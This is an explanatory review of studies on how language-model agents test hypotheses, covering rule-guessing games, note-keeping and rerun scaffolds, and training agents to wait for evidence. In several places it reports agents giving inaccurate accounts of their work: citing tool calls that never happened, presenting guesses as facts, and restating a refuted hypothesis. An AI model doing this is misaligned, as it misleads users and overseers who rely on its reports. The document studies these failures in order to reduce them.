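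A smaller experiment in the same paper separates choosing a test from thinking of the right rule. The researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of the possible rules and said that each was equally likely. The models had only four tests and five guesses, but with the plain prompt they succeeded 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% in the main game. Each starting triple had twelve possible rules, so five different random guesses would succeed 42% of the time. Even so, much of the difficulty in the main game probably lay in thinking of the right rule, which is van Fraassen's bad lot problem again. Here, Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, to about 2, but raised their success by no more than about two percentage points. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the game had become too easy for a better strategy to matter much.

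The scoring limits what the main game can show about premature commitment. Wason's students had to decide when they were sure, whereas these models had to guess every turn and got credit if any guess was right. A model could guess the correct rule at turn 10, abandon it at turn 11 and still succeed.

### Training the habit into a model

A prompt works only while it is in use, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to train the habit into two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning on. They had each model play 1,600 episodes with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and collected its 72,000 test turns, including the reasoning. They then fine-tuned the model to produce the same turns when given only the plain prompt. They included episodes that the model never solved and left out the turns in which it guessed the rule, so the training focused on choosing tests.

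The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on new number rules and two other tasks. In the Blicket test, which psychologists devised for children, some objects ("blickets") switch on a machine when placed on it. The player must work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs at least one of them, all of them or exactly one. In the mathematics task, a model attempted competition problems from AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME. After each wrong answer, the researchers told it the answer was wrong and asked it to try again, up to five times.

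| Success before and after fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| New number rules | 21% → 35% | 41% → 64% |
| Blicket test | 32% → 34% | 57% → 77% |
| AIME 2025, with retries | 33% → 60% | 73% → 80% |
| BeyondAIME, with retries | 30% → 40% | 52% → 54% |

The larger model's gains on the number game and the Blicket test were statistically significant, as were the smaller model's gains in mathematics. The smaller model's gain on the number game narrowly missed significance. Its success and its ratio on the Blicket test hardly changed, so a general habit of seeking disproof probably does not explain its better mathematics. It may have learned something simpler, such as trying a different approach when the first one fails. The mathematics task also leaves out the hardest step for an agent with a wrong diagnosis, which is suspecting the error without being told.

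For the larger model, the habit carried over to a new kind of puzzle, the Blicket test. But that test uses the same cycle of guess, test and feedback as the number game, and adding the Think-in-Opposites prompt to the untrained model worked better than the training (86%). Jhaveri and colleagues leave debugging and other tasks that use tools to future work.

### Hidden categories instead of numbers

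*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words, partly because models have probably read about the 2-4-6 task. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", and the three starting items come from a narrower category inside it, such as "vertebrate", so first guesses tend to be too narrow, as in Wason's game.

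On each turn, the player either tests three more items, stating its hypothesis and reasons, or guesses the rule. A second copy of the same model judges the items and the guesses. If a guess is wrong, the player is told so and continues. The game lasts up to 20 turns.

Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat won 75% of its games and GPT-5-Nano won 12%. Models that used a larger share of positive tests won less often (rank correlation –0.78). Positive tests made up 24% to 39% of the tests used by three of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.2-Chat, and 66% to 82% of those used by the models without extended reasoning. The judge's mistakes had no clear effect on which models won.

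Unlike Jhaveri and colleagues, Bertolazzi and colleagues checked how each guess overlapped with the true rule, using GPT-5-Mini to label every test turn. For every model except GPT-5.2-Chat, the guess was too narrow in more than half of those turns. Only a negative test could refute a guess that was too narrow, so a high share of positive tests was a handicap here.

In both studies, players who tried to disprove their guesses tended to win more. Extended reasoning was associated with more negative tests in the word game but lowered the ratio in the number game. The number game comparison is better controlled, because Jhaveri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the same models. It is also unclear how far positive testing causes failure in the word game. "Artifact", meaning a man-made object, was the hardest category for the models and the one with the most positive tests, so its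 difficulty may have contributed to both the failures and the positive testing.

GPT-5.2-Chat lost one of the "artifact" games even though 9 of its 14 tests were negative. It started with a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid, and guessed that the rule was about electromagnetic coils. It then tested a capacitor, a resistor and a diode, followed by a gear, a spring and a pulley. Both sets fitted the rule, and each refuted the guess it was meant to challenge. Later it learned that rocks, trees and rivers didn't fit, and that desks, sofas and lamps did.

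But it never guessed "man-made objects" and began to suspect rules about spelling and syllables instead. At one point it hypothesized that every word contained the letter "o" and tested "chair, car, computer". All three words fitted the hidden rule, but neither "chair" nor "car" has an "o", so the result refuted the hypothesis. On the next turn it still answered that the rule was the letter "o", and wrote that all three words contained one. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one such rule about the words themselves. A player that seeks disproof still has to read the result correctly and think of a better hypothesis.

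### Free tests and certain answers

The games isolate the skill of choosing a test that could show the current guess to be wrong, which is hard to see in a debugging trace. They do so by removing most of what makes that choice difficult for a working agent. A test uses up only a turn, the answer comes at once, and nothing breaks, so a player has no reason to weigh a quick look at a graph against a rollback that might delete data. Wrong guesses also have few consequences. In the word game, Llama-4-Maverick made almost seven guesses per game, in effect using the judge to do its testing. Wason noted that "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences", and an agent that applied seven fixes to a live database in the same way could do great damage.

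The feedback in these games is also meant to be reliable, so a single unexpected result is enough to disprove a rule. *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026) uses a game in which the player must work out which keys open which boxes, but the right key sometimes fails. In one run, GPT-5.2 had already found the correct rule when a key that should have worked failed. A player who treated every failure as a disproof would have rejected the correct rule. Klayman and Ha made the same point about noisy feedback.

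When tests are limited and noisy, an agent can also check the same idea too often. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 simulated protein variants. On an artificial landscape, simple scripted strategies used about 24% to 38% of their measurements to measure promising variants again. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used 75% to 94% this way, while Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% and often chose its winner from a single measurement. All five models finished with a worse variant than the scripts did.

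Giving the three heavy repeaters a tidy summary of their readings hardly changed how often they repeated measurements. Giving them a list of variants they hadn't tried reduced the repetition, and on real protein data two of them then chose much better variants. They had been repeating measurements largely because they had run out of new candidates worth trying.

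## Scaffolds that record or test explanations

Karim and Keon's models repeated fewer measurements once the prompt listed variants they hadn't tried, so the program around a model can change which tests the model runs. Several research groups have built scaffolds to do this. Some make the agent write down what it knows and what it only suspects. Others test an explanation for a failed run by changing one thing and starting the run again.

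### Notes in three parts

*Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026) describes SLEUTH, a prompt that makes an agent keep structured notes while it answers questions that need several lookups. In one example, the agent must find out who won the IndyCar race in the largest city of the state where the performer of *Mingus Plays Piano* came from. It has to identify the performer (Charles Mingus), his state (Arizona), its largest city (Phoenix) and then the winner (Mario Andretti).

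The notes contain confirmed facts, active hypotheses and open questions. After every tool call, the agent updates them in a fixed order and writes them out in full:

1. It copies new facts from the tool's output and gives the source of each.
2. It adjusts its confidence in each hypothesis, lists the facts for and against it, and adds any new hypothesis the evidence suggests.
3. It removes the questions it has answered and adds those whose answers would most change the ranking of the hypotheses.
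4. It carries out the action attached to the most important open question. If a hypothesis has reached high confidence, it answers instead.

Partway through the failed export, an agent's notes in this format might look like this.

| Entry | Statement | Attached fields |
|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | The export failed at 02:00 with "connection timed out" | Source: job log |
| Fact 2 | The 01:40 deploy cut the job's timeout to ten seconds | Source: deploy history |
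| Fact 3 | Other programs opened new connections normally at 02:00 | Source: their logs |
| Hypothesis 1 | The shorter timeout caused the failure | Confidence: medium. For: facts 1, 2. Against: none |
| Hypothesis 2 | The database ran out of connections | Confidence: low. For: fact 1. Against: fact 3 |
| Hypothesis 3 | The network faltered | Confidence: low. For: fact 1. Against: fact 3 |
| Question 1 | Does the job fail on the new timeout and run on the old one? | Action: run it on each, using a copy of the system. Priority: high |
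| Question 2 | What else changed since the last successful run? | Action: read the provider's notices. Priority: medium |

An agent that rereads these notes can't mistake "the shorter timeout caused the failure" for something it saw in a log. Question 2 could also lead the agent to the database's new address, which isn't on the list of hypotheses yet.

But Liu's "confirmed" facts are only observations, and hypotheses have no field showing whether they have been tested. The agent could raise hypothesis 1 to high confidence because two facts support it and none count against it, even though fact 1 fits all three hypotheses equally well. The prompt's instructions would then require an immediate answer. A field for the last test and the result each rival hypothesis predicted would record the missing information.

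### How much the structure helps

Liu tested the prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 405 questions that each took four reasoning steps and also tried versions with parts of the notes removed.

| What the agent kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the conversation | 42.0% |
| Free notes | 41.7% |
| Facts with sources | 49.9% |
| Facts and open questions | 47.7% |
| Facts and hypotheses | 48.9% |
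| Facts, hypotheses and open questions | 53.1% |

Free-form notes didn't help. Sourced facts accounted for most of the improvement, and adding only hypotheses or only questions to them didn't improve the score further. Combining facts, hypotheses and questions beat facts alone by 3.2 points, or 13 questions. A gap that small could be due to chance, but the full version also beat facts alone by 3.8 points on HotpotQA, an easier set of 7,405 questions.

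Unlike the plain agent, the structured versions also included an instruction to copy the answer word for word from the notes and a prompt late in the run to commit to an answer. Without the prompt to commit, the full version scored 49.1%, so the notes account for only part of the gain.

A weaker model, GLM-5, kept notes in the required format on only about 15% of its turns. It got 29.9% of the four-step questions right, compared with 37.8% when it used no notes. Liu then reworded the prompt and had the scaffold reject badly formatted replies without counting them against the turn limit. GLM-5 then kept proper notes on about 99% of its turns and scored 48.9%. Liu describes this as a 19-point gain from following the protocol, but the 11-point gain over using no notes is a better measure of what the scaffold adds, because using no notes is the realistic alternative.

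### Checking too much

Careful notes also made the agent slower to commit to an answer. Each agent had 20 turns, and without the prompt to commit, the SLEUTH agent ran out of turns on 24.7% of the four-step questions, compared with 17.8% for the plain agent. When they answered, the SLEUTH agent was right 64.6% of the time and the plain agent 51.1%, though some of that lead may have come from leaving more of the hard questions unanswered.

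Liu found the correct answer somewhere in the record of 92% of the runs that timed out, and concluded that the agents had found it but kept verifying. That probably gives the agents too much credit, because the answer would usually be in the record whether or not the agent had recognized it. Each question came with only 20 paragraphs to search, and agents of every type retrieved more than 90% of the relevant ones.

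To reduce timeouts, the scaffold prompted the agent to stop searching and answer from its notes if it had at least two facts by turn 14. Timeouts fell by 13.6 percentage points, to 11.1%, but correct answers rose by only 4 points. If the prompt left the other runs unchanged, about three in ten of the additional answers were right. Those extra answers help on a quiz, where a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, but an agent about to roll back a deploy might do much better to report that it doesn't know yet.

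The same prompt raised the plain agent's score only from 42.0% to 42.2%. Giving it to the SLEUTH agent at turn 6 lowered that agent's score to 48.1%, slightly below its score with no prompt, because the agent then answered before it had enough evidence.

Liu also tried replacing the time limit with rules about evidence. One rule told the agent to search for evidence that would separate its hypotheses, which is close to asking for a discriminating test. It scored 47.2%, against 49.1% with no rule. Liu explains that by the middle of a run there was often only one plausible answer, so the agent invented rivals to eliminate. This suggests that telling agents to separate hypotheses can hurt performance when only one is plausible. The result is less relevant to debugging, where several causes usually fit the same error message.

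SLEUTH also gives the agent no way to remove a fact once it is recorded. One question depended on the city where a person went to work during the California gold rush. The agent correctly noted that Samuel Brannan had worked in San Francisco, and looked for neighbouring cities. The question meant Sacramento, which Brannan founded, but with San Francisco in its notes the agent never considered another reading. In operations work, a recorded fact can also become false. "The database is at this address" was true at 01:40 and false ten minutes later. Liu suggests attaching a confidence level to each fact and flagging contradictions.

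All the tests used questions about fixed sets of paragraphs, where a search can't break anything or change the answer. They therefore don't show how well the notes would work in a live system.

### Competing explanations of a hardware bug

*FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) had a language model develop rival explanations for faults in chip designs. Chip designers use formal verification, in which software tries to prove that a design always obeys a stated rule. When the design breaks the rule, the software returns a counterexample, a cycle-by-cycle record of the signal values that lead to the violation.

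FVDebug works backwards from the violation and builds a graph of which signal values caused which others. A model goes through the graph and argues for and against each value being suspicious. Every suspicious value then becomes the start of a separate explanation. For each explanation, the model picks the part of the graph to read next, looks for evidence and updates its confidence. Weak explanations stay in the final report with their low scores, so an engineer can see what else the model considered.

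In one design, a circuit that adds up incoming numbers, the "ready to add" signal was inverted, so it was off when new data arrived. When asked only whether the signal showed a bug, the model worked out what the code would produce, saw that this matched a recording of the code running, and called the behaviour correct. This check could not reveal the bug, because such a recording matches the code even if the code is wrong. When the prompt required at least two arguments on each side, the model questioned the logic itself and identified it as the root cause.

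Another model scored the explanations for 38 hardware failures from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the known causes. The full system's best explanation averaged 0.956. Without competing explanations, the average fell to 0.795, about the same as for a model given only the recording and the code (0.783). Arguing for and against the explanations hardly affected this score, but the system's first proposed fix worked for 27 of the 38 failures with this step and 24 without it.

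The drop to 0.795 may not be like-for-like, because the version without competing explanations may have run on fewer failures. Bai and colleagues report that in this version the first fix worked 64.3% of the time, and one of the first five worked 82.1% of the time. These figures match 18 and 23 successes out of 28, but no whole number of successes out of 38 gives either one.

A column for evidence doesn't guarantee good evidence, either. In FVDebug's report on the adding circuit, the correct explanation ranked second, at 46.9% confidence against 48.5% for a vaguer one. The evidence listed for the correct explanation included a claim that a low input signal had blocked the addition, but in the line of code quoted just above that claim, a low input allows the addition.

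### Receipts and memories

An agent that writes its own notes can cite a log it never opened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes a way to prevent this. The program that runs the tools writes a receipt for each call, listing the number of results and the main facts, and signs it with a key the model can't access. The model labels each claim in its answer and names the receipt behind it, and the program checks the claim against that receipt.

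On 1,800 constructed answers, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 82.3% of inferences presented as facts. It wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. The reported overall detection rate is 91%, but the rates for the six types of error average 87%, and the two figures should match because the types were equally common.

Receipts would do little to catch the untested explanation of the failed export. If the agent labels "the deploy caused this" as an inference, the program checks only that its premises appear in the receipts. They do, because the deploy and the error both happened, but the program doesn't examine the reasoning that connects them. Catching an inference presented as fact also depends partly on the model labelling it correctly, and the model may mislabel a guess that it has started treating as fact.

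Long-term memory can keep the same information with a claim, although Kwon's two memory products dropped it. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stores a verdict with each lesson an agent takes from a task. A second model judges whether the task succeeded, whether the evidence was consistent, whether the actions worked and whether the lesson would generalise. The stored verdict includes the score, the confidence, a label (success, failure or uncertain) and the time of the judgment. Lessons that score too low don't enter later prompts as advice, though some stay in memory as provisional.

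The researchers compared MemGuard with a simpler system that used the second model's verdict only to decide what to store, then discarded it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, MemGuard solved 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. MemGuard also merged duplicates, settled conflicts and retired old lessons, so the gain can't be attributed to the stored verdicts alone.

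MemGuard mainly judges whether a run went well, so the mistake in the export case can still happen. If the job works after the rollback only because of the restart, the run looks like a success, and "short timeouts break the export" could enter memory with a good score. The judgment of evidence might catch this, but only if the second model identifies the restart as a second change.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, link every summary to the page of the raw log it came from. When a summary seems to lack the detail needed to answer a question, the system goes back to the log. The links raised accuracy on questions about long conversations from 83.6% to 85.1%, and from 77.5% to 81.7% on the questions for which the system went back to the log. The links don't record how anyone tested a claim, but an agent can follow them to check whether a summary dropped a qualifier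 such as "probably".

### Changing one step and running again

Other scaffolds run the experiment as well as recording it. An early one was AutoSD, which Sungmin Kang and colleagues built in 2023 to automate Zeller's procedure. A language model receives a faulty program and a failing test, then writes a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment, such as a command for the debugger. The scaffold runs the experiment and returns the observation, and the model decides whether to keep or reject the hypothesis before it writes a repair. AutoSD performed about as well as other repair systems of its time. In a study with 20 participants, people who saw AutoSD's explanations judged repairs more accurately for five of six real bugs and took about as long as people who didn't.

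Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, apply the idea to failures of the agents themselves. They mainly studied teams in which one agent, the orchestrator, makes a plan and gives instructions to others, including one that browses the web. Many researchers ask a model to read the record of a failed run and name the step that went wrong. Ma and colleagues call the result an untested hypothesis and test it:

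1. A model divides the failed run into attempts, each starting where the orchestrator made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a step that it thinks caused the failure and says why.
3. It turns that diagnosis into an edit, either to the plan or to an instruction.
4. The scaffold restores the run to the moment before that step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

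A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three new runs succeed. It counts as refuted if at least two runs carried out the edit faithfully and still made no real progress. It counts as partly validated if the runs got measurably further but fewer than two succeeded. Any other result is inconclusive.

| Source of the failed runs | Diagnoses tested | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
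|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

DoVer confirmed or refuted about 30% to 60% of the diagnoses, not counting partial validations. In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent couldn't find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, and it did, but the task failed as before. The agent had already opened that file in the original run, so anyone reading the log closely could have rejected the diagnosis without an experiment.

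The inconclusive results helped the researchers improve the agents' tools. In one case the edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no command for that and scrolled down a single screen. The researchers added the command and improved the handling of PDF files, and DoVer could then solve three cases that had been inconclusive. A scaffold that had to label every diagnosis right or wrong would have hidden the missing command.

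A validated diagnosis can still be wrong. Agents don't behave the same way twice, so some failed runs would have succeeded on a second try from the same point. The main comparison doesn't include a rerun without the edit as a control, like the placebo restart in the export case. A good instruction may also rescue a run whose real mistake was somewhere else. If a faithful edit has no effect, the diagnosis may still be right and the proposed fix poor.

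DoVer compares well with self-criticism. Ma and colleagues had a model review the whole failed run and then either revise the answer or advise the agents for one more round. Neither method fixed any of the 26 failed GAIA cases, while 17.6% of DoVer's reruns on that set succeeded. The agents ran on GPT-4o, so the rates would probably differ today.

### When the repair contains the answer

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests each step of a failed run without first diagnosing the failure. A model proposes three corrected versions of the step, and the scaffold works out what would have followed from each. If any version leads to a correct final answer, the scaffold treats the step as causally responsible and keeps the successful version that changes the fewest words. Across four benchmarks, from school mathematics to medical web searches, CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299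 failed runs (42.7%).

Much of this testing relies on prediction, because only tasks with code to execute can be rerun. For the two web-search benchmarks, a model predicted whether the altered run would have succeeded. Bonagiri and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the mathematics problems, which the main text lists under prediction and the appendix under execution.

The model that proposed the corrections also had the right answer in its prompt, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one web-search benchmark, where it had been only 21.9%, and by 6 points on the other. It made little difference on mathematics and slightly improved results on programming. On at least the first web-search benchmark, a "responsible" step may often have been just a convenient place to insert the answer.

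Even when reruns are done honestly, a step that can make a failed run succeed may not be the one that caused the failure. Similarly, a restart can get the export running without revealing why it failed.

On the programming benchmark, a much simpler method, in which the model criticised and rewrote its own program, fixed 80.3% of its failures, while CausalFlow fixed 41.2%. CausalFlow's edits were smaller, which helps an engineer who wants to know what was wrong, but there is little reason to prefer it when the only goal is a working program.

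### Does the same mistake come back?

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on new cases, whereas a rerun uses the case that suggested the explanation. Suppose an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet and stops without saving the report. It might tend to stop after the calculation when the task also requires a file. To test this explanation, ProbeAgent builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change everything else, such as a database query whose result has to be saved in a different type of file. It runs the same agent on these tasks, and another model judges whether the agent makes the same mistake.

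A mistake counts as a habit of the agent only if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the new tasks, with at least three tasks tested. Of 239 explanations, 119 reached this stage.

| Result on the new tasks | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Mistake never recurred | 48 (40.3%) |
| Recurred in fewer than two-thirds of tasks | 26 (21.8%) |
| Recurred in at least two-thirds of tasks | 20 (16.8%) |
| Fewer than three tasks tested | 25 (21.0%) |

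Only one in six of these supposed habits met the standard, so a team that had rewritten its scaffold to fix each of them would often have wasted its effort. But an explanation that fails this test may still be right about the original run, because the agent could have made the mistake for the stated reason and not repeated it.

Every new task contains the suspected trigger, so all of them are positive tests in Klayman and Ha's sense. An agent that stops early on most tasks of any type will also stop early on most of these, and the explanation will pass even though the trigger doesn't cause the early stopping. Comparing these tasks with ones that lack the trigger would show whether the trigger makes a difference.

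The tests themselves had to be checked. Huang and colleagues' system made 1,451 attempts to build a task. Automatic checks confirmed that a reference solution passed and that doing nothing failed, and 349 attempts were rejected at this stage. A reviewing agent then rejected another 638, most often because an agent could have passed by taking a shortcut. An agent that writes a test for its own explanation has no such reviewer unless the scaffold supplies one.

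### Trials in coding agents

Many programmers tell their coding agents to find the cause of a bug before attempting a fix, or to keep a log of hypotheses. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of either instruction, in which the same agent attempts the same real bugs with and without it.

The most closely related results are mixed. AutoSD kept a hypothesis log and repaired about as many bugs as systems without one, though it followed a fixed routine and used far weaker models. FVDebug's competing explanations seemed to help with hardware faults, though there is doubt about the number of cases. MemGuard improved results on real software repairs, but it stores lessons between tasks and doesn't require an agent to test anything during a task. SLEUTH has the most relevant notebook, but it hasn't been tested on bugs.

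Fix rates alone wouldn't show whether a hypothesis log is useful, because the log might keep the next engineer from being misled about the cause even if it doesn't change the number of repairs.

### Can a scaffold cure the habit?

Ríos-García and colleagues, whose science agents often left claims untested, think that work on scaffolds cannot fix this problem. In their analysis, the choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance in results.

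That figure fairly summarizes their comparison, but it can't support such a broad conclusion. They compared two general-purpose scaffolds, neither of which recorded hypotheses, prompted the agent for rival explanations or blocked an answer until the agent had run a test. They annotated reasoning only in traces from one of the two, so the annotations couldn't show whether the other scaffold changed how the agents reasoned.

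A share of variance also depends on what the researchers choose to vary. Liu's results on four-step questions make this easy to see.

| | Plain scaffold | SLEUTH |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 53.1% |
| GLM-5 | 37.8% | 48.9% |

Changing the scaffold changes the average by 11.1 points with either model, and changing the model changes it by 4.2 points with either scaffold. The scaffold accounts for about 87% of the variance among the four averages. But the two models are close in ability and the scaffolds are very different, so this doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models. In the science study, by contrast, the scaffolds were similar.

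There is also direct evidence that scaffolds can change how much an agent investigates. In Cloud-OpsBench, GLM-5.1 collected complete evidence more than twice as often with the Codex scaffold as with a simple loop, though its accuracy did not rise as much.

The sceptics still have a good argument that a scaffold can show a model evidence but can't make it draw the right conclusion. In 96% of the four-step questions that SLEUTH's agent answered wrongly, it had retrieved at least three-quarters of the relevant paragraphs. One of the science agents submitted a molecular structure that it had just ruled out with its own test. Better-organised notes would have included that test result, but might not have changed the agent's answer.

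A scaffold could have stopped that submission, though, by refusing any answer that the agent's own notes list as contradicted until the agent explains the contradiction. It could also block a rollback until the agent has run a test that separates the rival explanations or has stated why no safe test exists. Liu's format check for GLM-5 shows that scaffolds can enforce rules of this kind, but it only checked that the notes had the right headings. A stricter check would need something to judge whether a test really separates the explanations. If that judge is another language model, it may make the same mistakes as the agent. If the check accepts any test, the agent can satisfy it with one that was bound to pass.

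## Training agents to wait for enough evidence

A scaffold can prompt an agent to think again before it answers, but the agent may just repeat itself. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used a scaffold that returned each agent's first answer and prompted the agent to check whether the evidence identified it. On simulated tabletop puzzles, untrained agents investigated further in only 2% to 17% of cases and otherwise repeated their first answer. The other option is to train the model itself.

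Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt (an episode), and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring episodes more likely. In the simplest version, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, and is called an outcome reward. A common complaint is that outcome rewards teach agents to guess.

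The best policy under an outcome reward is already to wait for enough evidence, as one of the tabletop puzzles shows. A red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 and found nothing, so the cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each further lift takes 5% off the value of a right answer. Guessing now earns 0.5 on average. Lifting cup 2 reveals where the cylinder is, so the agent can answer correctly and earn 0.95. An agent that maximised its average reward would guess only if a lift took more than half off the value of a right answer.

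### A lucky guess gets full credit

Training is difficult because the algorithm learns from individual episodes and must determine which steps deserve credit for the result. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, runs a group of episodes on the same task and credits every step of an episode with the difference between that episode's reward and the group's average.

Suppose an agent lifts cups 1 and 3 in each of two episodes. It then guesses cup 4 in the first, which is right, and cup 2 in the second, which is wrong. The evidence supported both guesses equally. Training still makes every step of the first episode more likely, including the guess, and every step of the second less likely, including the same two lifts.

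A careful episode can score lower than a guess. Suppose that in four episodes that have reached this point, the agent guesses in two and lifts another cup in the other two. A quarter of the time, both guesses are right and earn 1 each, while the careful episodes earn 0.95. GRPO normally divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which magnifies this small gap. The push towards guessing is then as strong as the push towards lifting when both guesses are wrong. Over many groups, training still favours lifting, but the signal is noisy. It also depends on whether the agent can use what it finds. If the agent named the right cup only half the time after seeing the cylinder, a lift would earn 0.475 on average, and guessing would be the better policy.

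When every episode in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and GRPO learns nothing from the group. By the end of Sin and colleagues' GRPO runs, 19% to 53% of groups were of this kind. Training with the outcome reward barely changed how often the models answered before they had sufficient evidence. The three untrained models did so in 69% to 86% of episodes, and the GRPO-trained ones did so in 72% to 89%.

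Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested the credit-assignment explanation more cleanly in *ECHO*. They trained a small model to identify a secret number by asking about its properties, such as whether it is even. The reward for each question was mainly the share of the remaining candidates it eliminated. Two training runs used the same game and rewards, but the first credited every question with the episode's total reward, while the second credited each question with its own. The model found the number in 8.0% of games before training, 14.7% after the first run and 45.3% after the second. It also asked fewer questions that eliminated nothing after the second run (18.6%, against 39.2% after the first).

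### Scoring each decision by the evidence

Sin and colleagues also score the agent's decision to stop. Their method, reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB), relies on the puzzle simulator, which contains the complete rules linking the hidden answer to what the agent sees.

1. Before each turn, the simulator lists every hidden arrangement the rules allow and crosses out those that contradict the agent's observations. Weighting the rest by their starting probabilities gives the exact posterior, which is the probability of each answer given the evidence so far. For the cups, it is one half for cup 2 and one half for cup 4.
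2. A teacher program looks ahead from these probabilities. It values an answer by its chance of being right, and a further step by the average value of the positions that step could lead to. Each turn carries a small deduction. The teacher also allows for how often the agent's answers prove right in practice, and demands more evidence if the agent is unreliable.
3. The agent proposes several alternative turns from the same point. The reward for each depends on how likely the teacher would be to take that action, on a logarithmic scale. Good actions score near zero and bad ones far below it.
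4. Training makes the turns that beat the average of the others more likely.

In the cups puzzle, another lift scores 0.00 and naming cup 4 scores −7.42, even if the cylinder is under cup 4. (A variant that also scores the agent's stated belief gives −0.07 and −7.49.) A lucky guess earns no extra reward because the reward depends only on what the agent could have known. The algorithm also no longer credits a lift for a later guess, because all the proposed turns start from the same evidence.

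Before each action, the agent writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". The main version of the reward doesn't depend on this line, so the agent can't increase its reward by writing a convenient one.

### More evidence before answering

Sin and colleagues trained three open models that read both images and text, each with 4 or 8 billion parameters. They trained them on HiddenGames, a set of seven simulated games that includes the cups and MineSweeper. They then tested the models on new games from that set and on two benchmarks absent from training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large scene and then chooses among eight or ten candidates. In RoboQuest, a simulated kitchen robot does jobs such as weighing parcels to find the odd one.

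| Average over the three models | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, untrained | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| Accuracy, outcome reward (GRPO) | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% |
| Accuracy, outcome reward plus a language model grading beliefs | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| Accuracy, RLVB | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |
| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, untrained | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
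| Episodes answered with sufficient evidence, RLVB | 51% | 12% | 74% |

Evidence counts as sufficient once the leading answer has a posterior probability of at least 0.95. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so there the agent must meet every evidence requirement of the task. RLVB raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

Nearly all the improvement came from waiting for more evidence. For every method, 66% to 92% of answers given with sufficient evidence were right, compared with at most 13% of those given with the least evidence. On RoboQuest, the trained agents gained 31.8 points by answering with more evidence and 0.3 points by answering better on the same evidence. On HiddenGames, they lost 8.5 points by answering worse on the same evidence.

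Depending on the model and benchmark, untrained models that also wrote belief lines answered on 3% to 68% of the turns where the line listed several possible answers and the evidence was insufficient. After RLVB, models answered on 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns.

### Confident on the wrong grounds

RLVB taught the agents to heed their own doubts, but it did not make those doubts consistently more accurate. Over all turns, the trained agents' lines matched the evidence more often in some settings and less often in others. Their steps were also no more informative. On HiddenGames, they chose one of the teacher's preferred steps 40% of the time, compared with 37% for the untrained models.

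On the tabletop puzzles, when a trained agent's line named a single answer, the agent committed about as often with insufficient evidence (78.5% of turns) as with sufficient evidence (78.6%). An agent that had wrongly dropped the other possibilities was about as likely to commit as one that had properly ruled them out.

Agents sometimes took one more step after settling on an answer. On the cups puzzle, one model lifted the cup it had named in 46 of 48 such steps. Klayman and Ha call this kind of check a positive test, and here it should expose a mistake. But when the model's belief was wrong, its next line repeated the same wrong answer in 66% of cases, so the agent must also read the result correctly for the test to help.

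In matched runs with one model, adding a reward for the belief line lowered accuracy on RoboQuest from 55.5% to 45.8%. Rewarding only the belief line resulted in 19.7% accuracy, below the untrained model's 34.0%. On HiddenGames, the extra reward made the model's belief lines match the evidence more often (57% of turns against 39%), but the model acted on them too readily. When a line named one answer while the evidence still allowed several, the model answered 95% of the time with the extra reward and 44% without it.

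Waiting longer also meant that the RLVB agents ended 19% of HiddenGames episodes without an answer, compared with 7% for the untrained models. Nearly all of these were in MineSweeper. In more than half of one model's unanswered MineSweeper episodes, the last ten turns added no evidence. The reward penalizes a useless step only slightly, so the agents had little reason to learn when further steps had stopped helping.

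### When questioning and belief hold each other back

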